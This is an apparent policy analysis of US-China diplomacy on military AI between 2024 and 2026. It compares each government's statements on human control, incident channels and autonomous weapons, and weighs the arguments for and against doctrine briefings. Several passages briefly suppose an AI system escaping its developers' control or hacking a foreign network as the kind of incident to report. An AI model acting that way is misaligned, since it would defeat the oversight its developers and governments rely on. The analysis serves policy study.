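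The argument about a race to the bottom depends on the two governments' motives. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If American officials cut reviews because they believe this, a convincing Chinese account of human oversight could weaken the case for the cuts. But it would not answer Hegseth's argument about speed, which would apply even against a careful opponent.

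In the CNAS article of May 2026, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler urged President Trump to revive talks on military AI with Xi, refresh the principles behind the political declaration, and have officers from both countries work out the details. They argued that an established policy gives the United States an advantage, because American diplomats can explain it with authority and use the meeting to warn China how the United States would respond to particular behavior. If China withdrew or used the meeting to grandstand, they argued, other countries would see which side had acted responsibly. Stokes and Remler cited this policy advantage in answer to the objection that any agreement would constrain the United States more than China, though they granted that China's record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal called for vigilance.

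This reasoning makes it easier for an American president to accept talks, but Chinese officials can read it too. They would have little reason to attend a meeting that its American supporters described as a way to gain an edge and embarrass them. Horowitz and Scharre appeal to a shared fear of accidents, which gives both governments a reason to take part. Stokes and Remler make the same appeal when they turn to examples.

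To cover those examples, the agenda would also have to go beyond Directive 3000.09. Stokes and Remler ask what happens if an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or if autonomous ships from the two countries collide. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed ships. An American delegation consisting only of people who administer the directive could describe its three signatures and legal review, but would need help from colleagues to answer either question.

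## What the United States and China have told each other so far

The United States and China conducted their talks on AI between May 2024 and November 2026 mostly through diplomats, economic officials and the two presidents. They agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has publicly said that it told the other who approves its autonomous weapons.

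### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023, at the meeting where they also restored high-level military contacts. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. His colleagues came from civilian bodies such as the science and industry ministries.

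Afterward each government published its own summary. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk. It added that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China also described the talks positively, but it objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither summary described a military policy or gave a date for a second round, and the two governments did not hold one before Biden left office.

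The presidents made more progress in Lima on November 16, 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published this statement. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares it with China's later statements on AI. The presidents also committed to developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way, as Xi had asked major powers to do the year before.

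The nuclear sentence names a particular decision and kind of weapon, so an official who heard it could ask precise questions. It doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response, although a president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on both. The two presidents stated a shared conclusion without describing how each country keeps a person in control, and their officials have not publicly explained those procedures.

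### A declaration neither country signed, and the Beijing summit

In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third conference on responsible military AI. Thirty-five of the 85 countries present endorsed a nonbinding declaration, but the United States and China did not. In the declaration, which is separate from the American-sponsored Political Declaration of 2023, the countries affirmed that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also supported sharing information about national oversight where security allows, which is close to what countries would do in a doctrine briefing.

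The United States had endorsed the document from the previous conference, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not. By 2026 the two countries probably had different reasons for staying out. The Trump administration was wary of international rules on AI, and China preferred to negotiate them at the UN. Neither country can now point to a commitment by the other to explain how it oversees military AI, though either might still agree to a private exchange.

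When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Many observers had expected them to address AI safety as well. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a forum run from Stanford University, specialists were uncertain how promising the newly announced consultation channels were.

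China later linked the AI talks to the phrase about strategic stability. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that exchanges with the United States on AI were "integral" to this vision of the relationship, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This link gives Beijing a reason to keep talking while relations are good, but it also suggests that Beijing could suspend the AI talks over something unrelated, as it did with military talks in 2022 because of Taiwan.

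### September 2026: one dialogue with two names

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as economic and trade talks that also covered AI. The Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan.

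China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). So the AI talks had moved from diplomats and national security staff to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He met often and had their presidents' confidence, but neither was responsible for weapons.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published the American version of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China Military published the Chinese version in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China also published a separate account of the presidents' meeting. The table compares what the two governments wrote about AI and military contacts. It uses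 the American wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese meeting account quoted by Lonergan.

| Subject | American text | Chinese texts | In both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue | Yes, under different names |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Yes |
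| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | Nearly |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" | Yes |
| Misuse | Not in the AI passage | The countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | Only in China's |
| Human control | Not in the AI passage | "AI must be kept under human control" | Only in China's |
| People in military decisions | Not in the AI passage | Not in the list of results | No |

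The first four rows match so closely that the two governments' officials must have negotiated the wording. The governments therefore agreed to talk and to report incidents, but only China made the statement about human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also contrasts Xi's call at the White House for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) as its name for AI in general, but many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese officer could reasonably wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a fault in the simple program that steers a drone. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two presidents agreed to use the American term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

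It is also unclear what kind of incident the channel is for. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving either side's models, which suggests he means an AI system that escapes its developers' control or hacks a foreign network. If an American unmanned vessel rammed a Chinese ship, the two navies might not know whether to use this channel or their existing maritime contacts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

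A second possible route for such a case is at the end of the Chinese list, outside the eight numbered results. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes this agreement to the Chinese statement. The memorandum would involve the military officials missing from the AI dialogue, but the Chinese text does not connect it to AI.

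### November 2026: the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described his plans for the next round in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The second topic could include human-control policy for weapons, but Bessent did not say it would.

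Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The comparison for November is therefore between American officials' spoken remarks and a Chinese text.

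| Subject | What American officials said | What Xinhua reported | In both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in military decisions | Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved | Nothing | No |
| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected an exchange of practices on human judgment | Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | A similar aim, but no shared commitment |
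| Joint safeguards | Trump said the leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks | In part |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expected one | Nothing | No |
| Incident channel | Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set it up | Nothing new after September | Not in November |
| Cooperation on AI | Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not be affected by competition | Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" | In part |

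Xinhua attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone, but reports that both sides agreed on other matters. Trump's remark about guardrails, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke cited in December, gave no details. On the day of the meeting he also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He may accept bilateral rules that he would oppose globally, but he has not said which ones.

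Bessent described the agreement in three ways in a single interview: that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a person's involvement.

Suppose a general orders an attack by 200 drones that find and strike their own targets. The order satisfies the third version because a person was involved in launching the operation. Whether it satisfies the second depends on what counts as autonomous. On a strict reading of the first, a person would have to take part in each drone's choice of target, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require. The United States would have to change its policy to comply with that reading, but its current policy probably already complies with the third version.

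China's silence has several possible explanations. Xi may have agreed only to a general principle that Bessent later made more specific. Xi may instead have accepted Bessent's version without wanting to publish it. Or Chinese officials may have considered that version part of keeping AI under human control. The Lima statement gives some reason to favor the first explanation. China published that statement's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, once the two sides had settled the wording, so it could have done the same in Shenzhen.

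Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. A Chinese planner who relied on the arrangement might wrongly expect American forces to stop using weapons that the Pentagon still considers lawful and useful. An American planner could make the same mistake about China and would have even less published policy to check.

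It is uncertain whether the AI exchange planned for November took place, or whether any military officers took part if it did. EconoTimes still described the exchange as due on November 17, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate session. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Judging the meetings as doctrine briefings

The table shows whether, at each step, the two governments explained a policy, could question each other, and scheduled another meeting. It relies on what they have made public, so it may miss candid private exchanges.

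| Step | Policy explained | Chance to ask questions | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | General approaches to AI risk | Yes, between officials | No date announced |
| Lima, November 2024 | A shared rule on nuclear decisions, without procedures | At the presidents' level | No AI meeting announced |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | None, since both declined to sign | No bilateral session known | None |
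| Beijing, May 2026 | No military AI policy known | At the presidents' level | Xi's visit to Washington |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Plans for a dialogue and incident channel | Yes, in New York | An exchange in or by November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A principle on military decisions, reported only by the American side | At the presidents' level | The presidents' meeting in Miami |

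The Geneva meeting was closest in form to a briefing, because specialists compared approaches and could follow up on what they heard. The clearest statement about military policy came from the Lima meeting. The September agreement improved on Geneva by being the first to set a time for another exchange. But no meeting so far is known to have had officials present a specific military policy they administer and take questions about it.

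Frank Carlucci could at least question the minister responsible for the Soviet forces in Bern in 1988. If Bessent asked who has the authority to suspend an autonomous Chinese weapon, He Lifeng would probably have to refer the question to the Central Military Commission.

### The case for going further

Lonergan, a political scientist, argues that the new talks should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no means of verification or enforcement. These limits make the talks less ambitious but easier to accept. Trump can, for example, say that "whoever wins AI wins" and still let an official explain which decisions the Pentagon leaves to people.

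She also identifies a shared interest, since both governments worry about AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. China warned in its 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to "strategic miscalculation", and the Lima statement suggests that this worry can produce agreed language. However, Lonergan notes that China's leaders also think about AI risks in terms of the Communist Party's security. An American delegation that wanted to discuss drones could find its Chinese counterparts more concerned about AI systems that might threaten the party's rule.

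The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit organization in California, favors making talks routine. The post *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Routine talks would at least let officials learn who their counterparts are and what authority they have. Beijing would be less likely to refuse calls, as it did after the balloon incident of 2023, only if it came to see them as useful to itself.

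The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have concentrated on defining terms and on possible limits. In 2020 the leaders of its two sides, retired American general John Allen and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, argued that their countries should discuss which targets AI-enabled weapons must never attack. Their colleagues' glossaries would be useful now, because defining "involved", "major" and "decision" in both languages would show officials which of Bessent's three versions Xi had accepted, if any.

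In October 2026, experts at a Brookings event discussed practical ways to run the new dialogue, which the Chinese state newspaper China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial experts can propose an agenda and test definitions without committing their governments, but they can tell each other what a defense ministry will do only if someone in that ministry has told them.

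Several former officials want the armed forces' use of AI on the official agenda. Colin Kahl and Ryan Hass, a former China director at the National Security Council, argued for this before the Geneva talks. Until 2023, Kahl ran the Pentagon's policy office, whose head is one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. Involving officers from both countries, as Stokes and Remler propose, would correct the main weakness of the talks between Bessent and He.

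### The case against

Critics' first concern is that talks will delay measures against China. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on China, accused the Biden administration of "zombie engagement", meaning that it pursued meetings for their own sake while holding back tougher policies. A government that has announced a dialogue has a reason to avoid spoiling it. But in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centers abroad. At least in that case, the prospect of talks did not stop the United States from acting.

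The risk that China will use the talks to gather intelligence depends on the subject. Explaining who approves a weapon reveals little if the approval rule is already public. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing advanced models is riskier, because a detailed account of how testers find a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. Using the incident channel to warn that a model has escaped its controls would also reveal a failure. The two governments could limit what an alert reveals by agreeing beforehand on what it must contain, such as the systems at risk and a person to call, and leaving out how the failure occurred.

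False reassurance is a more serious objection, and the Shenzhen meeting shows how it could happen. American voters and allies heard that China had agreed to keep people in military decisions, while Chinese readers heard only that Xi wanted AI under human control. Either side could draw the wrong conclusion even if the other were honest. Another summit that produced the same general language would increase this danger, but a briefing by lawyers and officers could reduce it, since they would have to say what the principle meant for particular weapons.

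All of this is harder because neither Bessent nor He can speak for his country's military on weapons. Supporters can reply that only the presidents' closest economic negotiators had enough political backing to start the talks. That justified beginning with Bessent and He, but it doesn't justify leaving out the defense ministries once the talks turn to military decisions.

### Chinese objections to transparency

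Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that openness favors the stronger side. They say a country with fewer weapons and less extensive surveillance protects itself partly by keeping an opponent uncertain. They therefore ask the most powerful military to disclose first, and they resist equal disclosure as unfair. American officials reply that China's forces have grown too large for this argument, and that China's secrecy about them makes its neighbors assume the worst. A Chinese official could answer that the United States still has bases and allies near China, while China has nothing comparable near the United States.

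The objection is strongest for numbers, locations and technical performance. It is weaker for a rule on which officer may suspend an attack, because an enemy could do little with the officer's rank. But a rule that names a headquarters could help an enemy decide what to jam or bomb. China could meet most of the American request by describing the level of command without naming the headquarters.

Beijing also argues that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about capabilities. It points to its no-first-use promise on nuclear weapons and to its description of its military policy as defensive. The United States replies that other governments can't verify intentions and that leaders may change them. China can reasonably respond that published American procedures don't show how a president would use the weapons either. The two kinds of openness complement each other, so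 a useful briefing would have China say more about its capabilities and the United States say more about its intentions.

A third Chinese complaint concerns safety rules for encounters at sea and in the air. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defense minister, said that foreign warships and aircraft could best prevent accidents by staying away from the waters and airspace near China. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis rules to a seat belt that encourages a reckless driver to go faster. The United States replies that international law allows its forces to operate there and that accidents could still happen with fewer patrols. China might prefer to ask why unmanned vessels are nearby before discussing how they avoid collisions. American officials could explain why the vessels are there without conceding that they have no right to be.

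Chinese officials also object to being asked for trust while Washington restricts China's access to chips. They raised this in Geneva, and their insistence on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" expresses the same grievance. The White House's version in May omitted "respect". Bessent replied in November that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Beijing is unlikely to fully accept that separation, because the chips the United States withholds could also run Chinese military systems. But chip restrictions do not prevent China from saying who approves its weapons, just as they did not prevent it from publishing the nuclear statement in 2024.

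China also insists that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, so that two powers do not set the rules for everyone. The Trump administration rejects global regulation, and American officials can argue that large UN meetings leave little time to question a single delegation. The Chinese position also leaves room for bilateral talks. In the same answer defending the UN's role, Guo said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue "and other channels".
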